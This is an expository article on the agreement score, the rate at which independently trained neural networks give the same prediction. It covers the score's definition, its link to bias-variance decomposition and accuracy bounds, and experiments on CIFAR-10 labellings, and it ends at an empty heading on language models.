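# Agreement between independently trained networks as a measure of how well a labelling generalises

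## How the agreement score is defined and measured

The agreement score measures how consistently neural networks extend a labelling from the examples they train on to new ones. For a labelling that sorts images into classes, one trains two networks on the same part of the labelled set, varying only the chance details of training, and counts how often they give the same answer on the rest. Frequent disagreement means that the answers depend on those chance details. Atanov, Filatov and colleagues proposed this score in *Task Discovery* (2022) as a way of judging labellings.

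The count is older than that use. In *On the Reproducibility of Neural Network Predictions*, Bhojanapalli, Wilber and colleagues (2021) studied its complement, disagreement, which they called "churn". They treated it as a nuisance for anyone who retrains a deployed model, and they credit Madani and colleagues with using disagreement to estimate generalisation error as early as 2004.

A labelling, which Atanov and colleagues call a task, assigns a class to every image in a set. The classes need not be meaningful. For example, the images in CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, can be labelled by whether they show an animal or a vehicle, by whether one particular pixel is greener than a certain threshold, or by coin flips. There are 2 to the power 50,000 ways to label 50,000 images with two classes, and people have names for very few of them.

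A network generalises on a labelling if, after training on some of the images, it also does well on the others. The usual measure is test accuracy, the share of test images on which the network's prediction matches the given label, averaged over training runs where more than one is available. Test error is one minus test accuracy. Both require correct labels for the test images, which is a problem when the labelling is arbitrary. *Task Discovery* (2022) illustrates this on its project page with a network trained on coin-flip labels. If the network's predictions on new images are declared to be the correct labels, its test error is zero. But a second network trained from a different starting point gives different predictions, so its test error on the same labels is not zero.

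### The definition

Fix a split of the images into a training part and a test part, and fix a learning algorithm: the network's architecture, the optimiser, the length of training. Because training involves randomness, this algorithm produces a whole distribution of trained networks from one labelled training set. Atanov and colleagues define the agreement score of a labelling τ as

AS(τ) = E_{w₁,w₂} E_x 1{ f(x; w₁) = f(x; w₂) }

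Here w₁ and w₂ are the weights of two networks from independent runs on the training images labelled by τ, and f(x; w) is the class that a network with weights w predicts for image x. 1{…} equals one if the two predictions match and zero otherwise. The inner average is over the test images, and the outer average is over pairs of runs. The score is the probability that two such networks agree on a test image, and one minus the score is the disagreement rate.

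*Let's Agree to Agree* (2019) defines the agreement score differently, as the largest fraction of a group of classifiers that give an image the same label. If ten networks split eight to two on an image, that score is 0.8, whereas only 29 of the 45 possible pairs agree, or about 0.64.

### Counting agreement

Atanov and colleagues split CIFAR-10's original training set of 50,000 images into 45,000 for training and 5,000 for testing. They labelled the training images, trained two copies of ResNet-18 (a common convolutional network) from different random initial weights for 100 epochs (passes through the data), and compared the two networks' predictions on the test images. This was enough training for the networks to fit every training label, whichever labelling they used, so the comparison has to use new images. On the training images, the two networks would agree perfectly even if the labels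 were assigned at random.

A version with ten test images fits on one line per network.

| Test image | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network A | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Network B | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Same answer? | yes | yes | no | yes | yes | yes | no | yes | yes | yes |

The networks differ on images 3 and 7 and agree on the other eight, so this pair gives an estimate of 0.8.

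The table has no row for the correct labels because the calculation doesn't use test labels. It uses the test images and, through the two training runs, the training labels. It also requires a second training run. *Model Agreement via Anchoring* (2026) observes that earlier empirical studies of agreement give no conditions under which independently trained models will agree, so in practice one usually has to train both networks and count how often their predictions match.

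### What differs between two runs

Training randomness covers everything that can differ between two runs on the same data. The network starts from random weights and trains on small batches of examples in shuffled order. Many training recipes also crop or flip images at random, or switch off random parts of the network.

Hardware is the least obvious source of variation between training runs. Computers round the result of each arithmetic operation, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digit of the sum. *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (2024) explains that different models of graphics processor (GPU) divide large matrix multiplications differently, and so perform the operations in a different order. Even on a single GPU, common software libraries let the order vary to run faster.

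One might expect the initial weights to matter a great deal and the rounding hardly at all. Summers and Dinneen (2021), in *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization*, varied one source at a time, with 100 runs for each, training a 14-layer network on the ten CIFAR-10 classes. Different initial weights produced an average disagreement of 10.7% between pairs of networks. Different data order produced 10.6%, and rounding alone 10.5%. They then changed a single weight, before training, by the smallest amount the number format allows. Disagreement came out at 10.6%. Training a deep network amplifies any difference, however small, until it reaches roughly the same size. (The same one-bit change to a linear model altered no test prediction at all.)

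Bhojanapalli and colleagues found the sources of randomness less interchangeable. On a CPU with nothing held fixed, their 32-layer network disagreed with its reruns on about 8% of CIFAR-10 test images. Fixing the initial weights lowered this to 5.7%, and fixing the data order as well lowered it to zero. On a GPU, fixing both still left 3.7% disagreement, all from rounding. Rounding therefore accounted for about half of the usual disagreement here, compared with nearly all of it in the one-bit experiment. Training length may explain some of this difference, since Jordan (2023) repeated the one-bit experiment in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* and found that the result depends on how long the network trains.

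Atanov and colleagues varied initial weights, data order and GPU rounding separately, and varying any one of them was enough for the agreement score to distinguish labellings based on CIFAR-10's original classes from random ones. But the score depends on the learning algorithm and on what is varied, as well as on the labelling, so two scores are comparable only if the algorithm and the sources of variation are the same.

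Networks with similar accuracy can still disagree. In Summers and Dinneen's experiment, the networks averaged 90.0% accuracy with a standard deviation of about a quarter of a percentage point, but they gave different answers on one image in ten.

### Reference points

If every source of randomness is fixed, the second run reproduces the first exactly and the agreement score is 1, whether the classifier is good or useless. A score of 1 is therefore informative only if at least one source of randomness was free to vary between runs.

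Two networks whose predictions on new images are unrelated still agree on some images by chance. If each assigns class 1 to half the images, they agree about half the time, so the baseline for balanced two-class labellings is about 0.5. Random labellings of CIFAR-10 do score near this baseline. With ten equally common classes the baseline is 0.1, so a score of 0.6 is far above chance for ten classes but only slightly above it for two.

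Class imbalance raises the agreement expected by chance. If two unrelated networks each predict class 1 for a share q of the images, they agree with probability q² + (1 − q)². This is 0.50 for balanced classes and 0.52 for "animal or vehicle" on CIFAR-10, which puts six of the ten classes on one side. It rises to 0.82 at a 90/10 split and 0.98 at 99/1, and a labelling that puts every image in one class trivially gets a perfect score. Atanov and colleagues had this problem when they used untrained, randomly initialised networks as a source of labellings, because such networks usually gave nearly every image the same class. They fixed it by ranking the images by the network's raw output and splitting the ranking in the middle. For their human-made labellings, they grouped CIFAR-10's ten equal classes five against five, which keeps chance agreement at 0.5.

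When the predicted classes are unbalanced, Cohen's kappa, a statistic from the study of human raters, can correct the agreement score for chance. It subtracts the agreement expected by chance from the observed agreement, then divides by the largest value that difference could have taken. A score of 0.85 with balanced predictions gives (0.85 − 0.5) / 0.5 = 0.70. The same score with a 90/10 split gives (0.85 − 0.82) / 0.18, or about 0.17, which is barely better than chance. *Beyond accuracy* (2020) uses kappa to measure whether two classifiers make errors on the same images, which requires the correct labels, unlike kappa on the predicted classes. The plain agreement score isn't corrected for chance, so interpreting a high score requires knowing how the predictions are split between classes.

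### The precision of an estimate

The agreement score is defined as an average over all possible pairs of runs, but it is usually measured with one pair and a few thousand images. If the test images are a random sample, the standard error of the measured share is √(AS(1 − AS)/n), where n is the number of test images. For a score of 0.85, about what CIFAR-10's human-made labellings reach, and n = 5,000, the standard error is 0.005, which gives a 95% interval of roughly 0.84 to 0.86. This is precise enough to distinguish 0.85 from 0.5, but not to reliably rank a labelling at 0.85 above another at 0.84. For the ten-image example above, the standard error is 0.13, which is too large for the measured 0.8 to be useful evidence.

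The formula assumes that whether two runs agree on one image is nearly independent of whether they agree on another. This would be false if some pairs of runs were more alike overall than others. Jordan's results suggest that this is rare among fully trained networks. He trained the same network 60,000 times on CIFAR-10 and checked whether errors on different test images occur independently from run to run. In one example, 36.2% of the networks classified one image correctly and 60.7% classified another correctly. If these events were independent, 21.97% of the networks would get both right, and 21.83% did. Treating the errors as independent, he calculated that test accuracy should vary between runs with a standard deviation of 0.145 percentage points, and the observed figure was 0.149. After only four epochs of training, the calculated figure was 0.22 and the observed figure was 0.56, so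 badly undertrained networks do differ in overall quality.

Jordan measured accuracy, not agreement, but if a network's answers on different images vary independently, so do the matches between two networks. Bhojanapalli and colleagues' results are consistent with this. They found a disagreement rate of 7.96% with a spread of 0.22 percentage points, which is below the formula's maximum of 0.27 for CIFAR-10's 10,000 test images.

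R runs yield R(R − 1)/2 pairs, so Summers and Dinneen's 100 runs gave 4,950, though pairs that share a network are not independent evidence. Averaging over pairs reduces the uncertainty from which networks happened to be trained, but not the uncertainty from which images ended up in the test set. The bootstrap is a convenient way to estimate the uncertainty from the test images, and it also works for kappa, where the simple formula no longer applies. The procedure is to draw test images with replacement, keep both networks' answers for each, recompute the statistic, and repeat many times. *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (2025) recommends the bootstrap for the kappa-based comparison of errors and notes that such figures have often been published without any interval.

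### Variance without bias

Statisticians divide test error into variance, which comes from predictions that differ between runs, and bias, which comes from the runs' average prediction differing from the label. The agreement score concerns the variance and contains no information about the bias, because it is computed without test labels.

In the ten-image example, the networks differ on two images, and on each of these exactly one network must be right, whatever the labels are. On each of the other eight, both are right or both are wrong, and the table doesn't show which. The pair's average accuracy is 0.9 if all eight shared answers are right and 0.1 if all eight are wrong, but the agreement is 0.8 in both cases. High agreement means there is a stable answer, but only labels can show that it is the intended one.

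The score also leaves out some of what statisticians ordinarily count as variance. Both networks train on the same images with the same labels, so any quirk of that training set affects them equally. *What Interpolators Store and What They Express* (Nikolaou, 2026) uses a broader quantity, the variability of a prediction when both the training sample and the random seed are redrawn. This variability can be large even when two runs on the same training set agree perfectly. For example, the nearest-neighbour rule, one of the paper's test cases, copies the label of the most similar training example. With a fixed way of breaking ties, the rule has no randomness, so two runs on one training set would agree on every prediction. But on a synthetic problem with 4,096 noisily labelled training examples, its error was 0.125 above the lowest achievable error of 0.15, and its predictions varied across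 training samples by an average of 0.64 bits, where a fair coin flip counts as one bit.

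## What agreement implies about test error, in mathematics

When every run uses the same training examples, test error can be split into bias and variance so that the variance is exactly half the disagreement rate. Every limit that an agreement score places on test accuracy follows from this split.

### Splitting the error

Take one test image, and suppose that a network trains on the same labelled examples a very large number of times, each time with fresh randomness. Let q_c be the share of runs that predict class c for this image, and let q be the list of these shares. If 10% of the runs predict class 0 and 90% predict class 1, then q = (0.1, 0.9). The correct label fits the same format as a list e, with a one in the position of the correct class t and zeros elsewhere (a "one-hot" label). The expected error at this image is the share of runs that get it wrong, 1 − q_t, and it can be written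 as

1 − q_t = ½‖q − e‖² + ½(1 − ‖q‖²)

where ‖·‖² means the sum of the squared entries. To check this, expand the first term. Since e has a single one, at position t, ‖q − e‖² = ‖q‖² − 2q_t + 1, and half of that is ½‖q‖² − q_t + ½. Adding the second term cancels the ‖q‖² and leaves 1 − q_t.

The first term is the squared bias. The second is the variance, and the label e does not appear in it.

Two independent runs both predict class c with probability q_c², so they agree on this image with probability ‖q‖². The variance is therefore half the probability that they disagree. Averaging over the test images gives

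test error = squared bias + (1 − AS)/2

This decomposition comes from Kohavi and Wolpert's *Bias Plus Variance Decomposition for Zero-One Loss Functions* (1996). They wanted to split the misclassification rate without the negative variances that an earlier proposal allowed. Their version also has a noise term for inputs whose correct label is uncertain. This term is zero here because each test image has one fixed label.

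An example with two classes and three test images shows how squared bias and variance add up. If a fraction p of the runs classifies an image correctly, the squared bias for that image is (1 − p)² and the variance is p(1 − p).

| Test image | Correct runs | Error | Squared bias | Variance | Chance that two runs agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.82 |
| 2 | 50% | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
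| 3 | 10% | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.09 | 0.82 |
| Average | 50% | 0.50 | 0.357 | 0.143 | 0.713 |

Images 1 and 3 have the same variance and the same agreement, but the networks are nearly always right about one and nearly always wrong about the other.

The networks that Summers and Dinneen trained on CIFAR-10 had an error of about 10% and a disagreement rate of about 10.7%. By the formula, a little over half of their error was variance, and the rest was squared bias. The two parts need not be this close to equal. Test error matches the disagreement rate only when they are exactly equal, and *Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement* (2021) proves that this match holds in expectation under a calibration condition.

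### Estimating the variance from a few runs

In practice there are only a few runs, and Kohavi and Wolpert warn that replacing the true shares q with the observed ones gives biased estimates of both terms. For the variance, the size of the bias follows from a result in *Measures of Diversity in Classifier Ensembles* (Kuncheva and Whitaker, 2003). With L classifiers, the variance computed from observed shares is (L − 1)/(2L) times the average disagreement between pairs. Kuncheva and Whitaker proved this for right and wrong answers, but the same algebra applies to predicted classes.

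With two networks, the variance computed from the observed shares is one quarter of the disagreement rate, when it should be one half. Suppose the networks disagree on two test images out of ten. On each of those two images the observed shares are (½, ½), which gives a variance of 0.25, or 0.05 averaged over all ten images. The right estimate is half of 0.2, or 0.10. With 100 runs the factor is 0.495, close to the correct one half. Counting agreement between distinct runs, as the agreement score does, avoids this error for any number of runs.

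### Disagreement that lowers the error

Error can fall as disagreement rises, although the decomposition seems to rule this out. If the share of runs that answer image 3 correctly rises from 10% to 30%, two runs agree on that image with probability 0.58, and the agreement score falls from 0.713 to 0.633. The average error also falls, from 0.50 to 0.433, because the squared bias falls by 0.107 while the variance rises by only 0.04. Both terms depend on the same shares q, so one rarely changes without the other.

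Domingos (2000), in *A Unified Bias-Variance Decomposition*, defines the terms differently, and his version makes this effect explicit. He takes the most common prediction over the runs as the main prediction. Bias is 0 if the main prediction is right and 1 if it is wrong. Variance, V, is the share of runs that depart from the main prediction. For two classes and fixed labels,

error = V where the majority is right, and 1 − V where the majority is wrong

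so variance raises the error in the first case and lowers it in the second. Image 1 has no bias and a V of 0.1, for an error of 0.1. Image 3 has a bias of 1 and the same V, for an error of 0.9. With more than two classes, a run that departs from a wrong majority may just give another wrong answer, so disagreement helps less.

Domingos also criticises Kohavi and Wolpert's definition because it can assign some bias to the best possible classifier. Suppose that 80% of identical-looking inputs belong to class 1 and 20% to class 0. The best classifier always predicts class 1, and its 20% error rate is unavoidable. Under Kohavi and Wolpert's definition, 0.16 of this error is noise and 0.04 is squared bias. The criticism seems fair, though it matters little for a fixed labelling, where the correct class is always certain. Their definition is more convenient here because its variance is exactly half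 the disagreement rate, but its bias term isn't zero even when 90% of the runs are right.

The error-lowering kind of disagreement is common, at least for older methods. Domingos trained decision trees of varying depth on 30 small datasets, with 100 resampled training sets for each. The variance on examples the majority got wrong typically cancelled much of the variance on examples it got right.

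Majority voting raises agreement but may not raise accuracy. In the original three-image example, replace each network with a committee of 101 independently trained networks that vote. The committees are almost always right on image 1, almost always wrong on image 3, and still split evenly on image 2. Agreement between two committees is about 0.833, up from 0.713 for single networks, but the average error is still 0.50 because the loss on image 3 cancels the gain on image 1. Nikolaou proves more generally that, with two classes, the chance that a committee departs from the majority answer shrinks exponentially with the number of voters, whether that answer is right or wrong.

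### Bounds on accuracy

Atanov and colleagues prove two inequalities that connect the agreement score with test accuracy. Fix the training labels, the split and the learning algorithm. The majority labelling gives each test image the class that most runs predict for it. Write ACC(h) for the average accuracy of the runs when h supplies the test labels. Then, for any h,

ACC(majority labelling) ≥ AS ≥ 2 × ACC(h) − 1

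The first inequality holds because no labelling can match more runs at any test image than the majority labelling, which picks the most common answer. If one network's predictions are used as the labels, the average accuracy of the other runs is therefore at most ACC(majority labelling). Averaging that accuracy over every choice of network gives the probability that two runs agree, which is the agreement score. In symbols, the sum of q_c² at each image is at most the largest q_c, because the q_c sum to 1.

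The second inequality rests on the fact that two networks which both match the label must match each other. For predictions a and b and a label c,

[a = b] ≥ [a = c] + [b = c] − 1

where a bracket equals one if the statement inside is true and zero otherwise. The right-hand side is 1 only if both predictions are correct, in which case the left-hand side is 1 as well. Otherwise the right-hand side is at most zero. Averaging over images and pairs of runs gives AS ≥ 2 × ACC(h) − 1.

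The second inequality can be rearranged as 1 − ACC(h) ≥ (1 − AS)/2, which means that test error is at least the variance. This follows from the decomposition by dropping the squared bias, which cannot be negative. The inequality gives an upper bound of (1 + AS)/2 on accuracy, but no lower bound.

The first inequality gives a minimum accuracy, but only for a labelling made from the networks' own predictions. In the three-image example, accuracy against the majority labelling is (0.9 + 0.5 + 0.9)/3 = 0.767, above the agreement score of 0.713, as the inequality requires. Accuracy against the actual labels is 0.50, below the agreement score.

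### The range that remains open

For two classes the bounds can be made exact. Let m be the share of runs in the majority at some image, so that m lies between ½ and 1. Two runs agree on that image with probability a = m² + (1 − m)², and solving for m gives

m = (1 + √(2a − 1))/2

The best-case accuracy, measured against the majority labelling, is the average of m over the test images, and the agreement score is the average of a. The curve of m against a is concave (it bends downwards), so for a given agreement score the average of m is highest when the runs divide in the same proportion on every image, and lowest when they are unanimous on some images and evenly split on the rest.

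CIFAR-10's human-made labellings have an agreement score of about 0.85. At a score of 0.85, if the runs split in the same proportion on every image, the best-case accuracy is (1 + √0.70)/2, or about 0.918. If the runs are unanimous on 70% of the images and evenly split on the other 30%, the best-case accuracy is 0.70 + 0.15 = 0.85. So the best-case accuracy must lie between 0.85 and about 0.92.

For arbitrary test labels the range is much wider. Accuracy is lowest when the labels are the reverse of the majority labelling, and it then equals one minus the best-case accuracy. With an agreement score of 0.85, accuracy can therefore be anywhere from about 0.08 to 0.92. Requiring balanced labels doesn't narrow this range, because if the majority labelling puts half of the images in each class, so does its reverse.

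| Agreement score | Best-case accuracy | Accuracy on arbitrary test labels |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.60 | 0.60 to 0.72 | 0.28 to 0.72 |
| 0.75 | 0.75 to 0.85 | 0.15 to 0.85 |
| 0.85 | 0.85 to 0.92 | 0.08 to 0.92 |
| 0.95 | 0.95 to 0.97 | 0.03 to 0.97 |
| 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 to 1.00 |

The last column widens as agreement rises. At 0.50, the lowest score possible for two classes, the runs divide evenly on every image and accuracy is 0.50 whatever the labels are. At 1.00, the networks could be right about everything or about nothing. (Scores just above the minimum are less conclusive than one might expect. A score of 0.52 still allows a best-case accuracy of 0.60.)

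High agreement is therefore necessary for high accuracy but not sufficient. Networks that average 95% accuracy on a two-class labelling must have an agreement score of at least 0.95² + 0.05² = 0.905, so a lower score rules that accuracy out. A higher score doesn't establish it, and Atanov and colleagues constructed train-test splits on which agreement mostly stayed high while accuracy was close to 0.5.

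With more than two classes, agreement no longer guarantees an accuracy above zero, because runs can agree 85% of the time without any of them ever predicting the correct class. The maximum accuracy at 85% agreement is about 0.922 for ten classes, close to the two-class maximum.

### Variation between training sets

Kohavi and Wolpert originally defined variance more broadly than the formulas above do. *Making Early Predictions of the Accuracy of Machine Learning Applications* (2012) quotes their definition as "how much the learning algorithm's guess bounces around for the different training sets" of a given size.

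The difference between the two has an exact expression. Let q_S be the class shares over runs on a training set S, and let q̄ be the average of q_S over all the training sets one might have drawn. Then

½(1 − ‖q̄‖²) = average of ½(1 − ‖q_S‖²) + average of ½‖q_S − q̄‖²

The left-hand side is the full variance. The first term on the right is half the ordinary disagreement rate, which can be measured with two runs on one training set. The second term comes from the choice of training set, and it counts as squared bias in the decomposition for a fixed split.

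Suppose that half of all possible training sets lead every run to predict class 1 for some image, and the other half lead every run to predict class 0. Two runs on the same set always agree, so the measured variance is zero, but two runs on separately drawn sets agree only half the time, and the full variance is 0.25. One of the two kinds of training set makes the networks wrong about this image every time, and retraining on that set would never reveal the error.

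Training sets that overlap also hide much of this variation. Five-fold cross-validation splits the data into five parts and trains five models, each leaving out a different part, so every example appears in four of the five training sets. Nikolaou shows that, under the nearest-neighbour rule, if the training example most similar to a test input has the wrong label, at least four of the five models predict that wrong label. At most one fifth of the models can therefore disagree with the majority, however noisy the labels are. Training on separate halves of the data removes the overlap, but each model then has only half as many examples.

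More generally, a variance figure covers only the randomness that was varied. *The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026) applies the same kind of decomposition to language models by asking one fixed model the same question at least 30 times and measuring how much of its error comes from inconsistent answers. For reasoning models from 2025, such as o3-mini and Sonnet 4, that share rose as the reasoning got longer. Because each measurement uses repeated answers from a single model, it doesn't show whether a second training run would have produced a model that makes the same mistakes.

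### When models must agree

The formulas so far start from a measured agreement score. *Model Agreement via Anchoring* is about when independently trained models must agree. Its main results are for models that predict a number and train on separate samples from the same source. Disagreement, D, is the average squared difference between two models' predictions. As with classes, it is twice the variance.

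The proof starts from an identity. Let f̄ be the model that averages the predictions of f₁ and f₂, and let MSE be the mean squared error. Then

D = 2 × (MSE(f₁) + MSE(f₂) − 2 × MSE(f̄))

Suppose the two predictions are 7 and 9 and the true value is 10. The squared errors are 9 and 1. The average prediction, 8, has a squared error of 4, so the formula gives 2 × (9 + 1 − 2 × 4) = 4, which is the squared difference between 7 and 9. If the true value is 100, the squared errors are 8,649 and 8,281, the average prediction has a squared error of 8,464, and the formula still gives 4.

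Rearranging the identity shows that the error of the averaged model is lower than the two models' mean error by exactly a quarter of their disagreement. Two models can therefore disagree a lot only if averaging them would reduce the error a lot.

For neural networks there is a limit to how much averaging can help. Two networks with n internal units each, placed side by side with their outputs averaged, form one network with 2n units. The average can't do better than the best network of that size. If R(n) is the lowest error that any network with n units can reach, and both models come within ε of it, then

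D ≤ 4 × (R(n) − R(2n) + ε)

So two near-optimal networks must agree closely if doubling their size would barely reduce the error. The same argument works for regression trees, with depth in place of the number of units. Gradient boosting builds a model by adding small corrections one after another. A related argument shows that disagreement between two such models shrinks in inverse proportion to the number of corrections, provided each is chosen precisely enough.

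The bound holds for any data, but how useful it is depends on how quickly the error curve flattens. If the labels lie between 0 and 1, the error can't keep falling by more than 0.1 each time the network doubles in size, so by about 2¹⁰, or 1,024, units there must be a size at which doubling lowers the error by at most 0.1. There the bound on D is 0.4 plus 4ε, which allows a typical difference of more than 0.6 between predictions on a scale from 0 to 1, too large to count as agreement. Requiring a drop of at most 0.01 lowers the 0.4 to a reasonable 0.04, but raises the guaranteed size to 2¹⁰⁰ units. According to the paper, real curves should flatten much sooner. It cites findings that error falls as a power of model size, with exponents typically between 0.05 and 0.5 for large networks. Each doubling would then cut the part of the bound other than 4ε by 29% at an exponent of 0.5, but by only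 3% at 0.05.

The theorem also requires both networks to come close to the lowest error possible at their size, which ordinary training doesn't guarantee. And it bounds the difference between their numerical outputs, whereas the agreement score compares the classes they assign. Outputs of 0.49 and 0.51 are almost identical, but a cut-off at 0.5 puts them in different classes.

The bound depends on the difference between R(n) and R(2n), so any error that both sizes share cancels out and, in the paper's words, "high accuracy is not needed for high agreement". The paper's example uses stacking, which combines the predictions of many base models by linear regression. Suppose that one base model in a million predicts perfectly and the rest are useless. A learner that combines 100 of them will almost certainly miss the perfect one, and so will a learner that combines 200. The error curve is flat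 at this point, so two independent learners with 100 base models each must agree closely, even though both have a large error.

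## Experiments that change the labels and hold the images fixed

The most direct way to test how labels affect agreement is to change only the labels and keep the images, the split and the learning algorithm the same. Atanov and colleagues did this on CIFAR-10 with two groups of 20 labellings, one based on the original classes and the other on coin flips.

### Class groupings and coin flips

For the first group, they put five of the ten classes on one side and five on the other. One grouping might have birds, cats, frogs, ships and trucks on the same side. There are 252 ways to choose five classes from ten, and they drew 20 at random. The groupings count as human-labelled because people assigned the underlying classes.

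The labels in the second group came from one coin flip per image and stayed fixed throughout training. Pairs of ResNet-18 networks trained on a class grouping agreed on about 85% of the test images, while pairs trained on coin flips agreed on close to 50%.

The coin flips also indicate how a typical labelling behaves. A fair coin makes each of the 2 to the power 45,000 possible labellings of the training images equally likely, so the 20 coin-flip labellings are a random sample of all of them, and their average score is an unbiased estimate of the overall average. Atanov and colleagues conclude that high-agreement labellings are not a large fraction of the total. Twenty draws can't narrow this down much further, because if 14% of all labellings had high agreement, a sample of 20 would still contain none of them about 5% of the time. The true share is probably far smaller, but showing that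 would take a different argument.

Coin-flip labels guarantee an expected test accuracy of 50%, because the flips for the test images are independent of everything in the training set, but they don't guarantee low agreement. A deterministic method such as the nearest-neighbour rule would have an agreement score of 1 on these labels, with an accuracy of about 0.5. The low scores of ResNet-18 are therefore a finding about neural networks, which extend random labels to new images differently on each run.

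The experiment shows that agreement depends on structure in the training labels, but accuracy must be measured separately. When Atanov and colleagues trained networks on about half of the images, the average accuracy on two-way class groupings was 81%.

Labellings based on human classes don't always score well. On TinyImageNet, which has 200 classes, class groupings made in the same way had agreement scores below 0.65. For two classes, a score of 0.65 limits average accuracy to (1 + √0.30)/2, or about 77%. Atanov and colleagues suspect the scores are low because the groupings separate classes with similar meanings, such as two breeds of dog.

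### Other networks, less data and less randomness

Atanov and colleagues repeated the comparison with a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which treats the image as a flat list of 3,072 numbers, and a small vision transformer (ViT), which cuts the image into patches of four by four pixels. Class groupings scored well above coin-flip labels on both, but lower than they did on ResNet-18. The lower scores fit the usual experience that convolutional networks generalise better from small image collections.

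Class groupings alone make ResNet-18 and the MLP look more alike than they are. Across these human-labelled tasks, the two architectures' scores had a correlation of 0.8, but the correlation dropped to 0.17 when Atanov and colleagues included labellings that an automatic search had found for ResNet-18.

With fewer training images, agreement on the class groupings fell, as expected when the data constrain the networks less. Agreement on the coin flips rose, although the two groups could still be told apart. Atanov and colleagues suggest that networks trained on very few random labels barely move from their initial state and so remain similar to each other.

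For this to work, untrained networks must already be similar, and to some extent they are. When Atanov and colleagues used 32 untrained networks to label CIFAR-10, the labellings matched each other on 68% of the images on average. The lowest possible value is 50%, because the names of the two classes are swapped whenever that improves the match. Without the swap, two networks that divide the images identically but use opposite names would disagree on every image, so the few training labels would also have to settle which side is class 1. The explanation is plausible, but they offer it only as a possibility. In any case, anyone who measures agreement on a small training set should compare it with the score of coin-flip labels at the same size instead of assuming a baseline of 0.5.

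Any one source of randomness is enough to separate the groups, even variation in the GPU's rounding. When only the rounding varies, both networks start with the same weights and see the same images in the same order, but if the labels are coin flips, they still disagree on many new images.

Atanov and colleagues tracked agreement during training and could tell the groups apart within 50 steps. At 512 images per step, the networks had trained on at most 25,600 images, less than one pass through the training set. They could not yet have memorised all of the random labels, so the low agreement on coin flips does not require the networks to fit them all first.

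### A green pixel and an untrained network

Two further labellings show that a labelling can have high agreement without meaning anything to people.

The first is the "green pixel task". Atanov and colleagues labelled each image by whether the green value at one fixed pixel position was above a threshold, set so that half the images fell on each side. Two networks trained on this labelling agreed on about 98% of test images, more than for the class groupings, and test accuracy was 96%. By the bias-variance decomposition, the 2% disagreement accounts for about one percentage point of the 4% error. The other three points are squared bias, so most of the error comes from mistakes the networks share.

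The network had learned the intended rule. Replacing every pixel except the chosen one with random noise barely changed its accuracy, but randomising only the chosen pixel reduced accuracy to 50%. A person looking at examples from the two classes would probably see no pattern and might reasonably think the labels were random.

For the second labelling, Atanov and colleagues divided the outputs of an untrained, randomly initialised ResNet-18 into two equal classes. Networks trained on such labellings agreed with each other about 85% of the time, as often as networks trained on the class groupings.

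Many different settings of the weights fit any given training set, and agreement depends on which of them training tends to reach. For the untrained network's labels, separate runs reach settings that assign similar labels to new images. A ResNet-18 can reproduce this labelling exactly, since a ResNet-18 produced it, but that does not explain the agreement, because a ResNet-18 can also fit coin-flip training labels exactly. The result is specific to the default initialisation scheme in the software library PyTorch, and Atanov and colleagues warn that other ways of choosing the weights need not produce high-agreement labellings.

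### Learning order and decision boundaries

Earlier experiments had compared real labels with random or partly random ones, using other measures of similarity. In *Let's Agree to Agree*, Hacohen, Choshen and Weinshall studied the order in which networks learn images. They trained many copies of a network and recorded, at various points in training, what share of the copies classified each image correctly. If the copies learned independently, an average accuracy of 50% would mean that about half of them were right on a typical image. But on real datasets, including ImageNet with 27 copies of a 50-layer network, either nearly all the copies were right about an image or nearly all were wrong, which showed that they were learning the images in much the same order.

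They summarised this pattern with a statistic that is 0 when the shares take only two values, such as 0% and 100%, and 2 when the shares follow a bell curve. For 100 small convolutional networks trained on photographs of small mammals, the statistic never rose above 0.22 during training. When they shuffled the labels among the same photographs, the networks still reached 100% training accuracy, but the statistic never fell below 1.07 on the training images or 1.35 on the test images. The photographs and the architecture were the same, so the change in labels caused the loss of a shared order.

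Networks do not always learn structured labels in the same order. Hacohen and colleagues also made an artificial dataset of striped patches, with 12 overlapping classes that differ in orientation and colour. Networks learned these classes, but in different orders, and the usual all-or-nothing pattern returned only partly, on the test images, at the end of training. Networks can therefore disagree considerably during training and still generalise.

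The order in which a model learns images depends on the learning method as well as the data. AdaBoost, which combines many simple classifiers, learned CIFAR-10 images in an order that had a correlation of only 0.35 with the networks' order. The correlation between AlexNet and ResNet-50 was 0.87, even though their error rates on ImageNet were very different (45% and 24%).

Hacohen and colleagues also trained groups of networks on separate parts of a training set and found an almost perfect correlation between the orders in which the groups learned to classify the examples in a common test set. This is mildly reassuring about the agreement score, which can't detect variation between training sets. But the correlation compares group averages, so individual networks could still differ.

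Somepalli, Fowl and colleagues (2022), in *Can Neural Nets Learn the Same Model Twice?*, measured how often two networks assigned the same class to points on the plane through three CIFAR-10 images. They used 2,500 points per plane, most of them blends of the three images, and averaged over 500 planes. This average is in effect an agreement score with blended images as the test inputs.

With a standard optimiser, two ResNet-18 networks agreed on 83.7% of the points, two vision transformers on 75.1%, and two MLP-Mixers (another architecture without convolutions) on 66.5%. Their test accuracies were 95.3%, 75.5% and 82.0% respectively. The MLP-Mixers were more accurate than the transformers but agreed with each other less often, so ranking the architectures by agreement would give a different order from ranking them by accuracy.

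Somepalli and colleagues also replaced 20% of the training labels with random wrong ones, the same in every run, and varied the width of ResNet-18. Very narrow networks agreed with each other, and so did very wide ones. Networks agreed much less at intermediate widths, near the point where they are just wide enough to fit the training data. There, the regions of the plane assigned to each class broke into small fragments, in different places on each run. With clean labels, agreement dipped only slightly at a similar width.

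Agreement was high again at ResNet-18's standard width, more than six times the width at which it broke down, even though the networks fitted almost all of the wrong labels. Completely random labels reduce the agreement of ResNet-18s to chance, but wide networks can apparently fit a substantial minority of random labels and still agree with each other. High agreement is therefore weak evidence that a training set is free of labelling errors.

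### Agreement between language models

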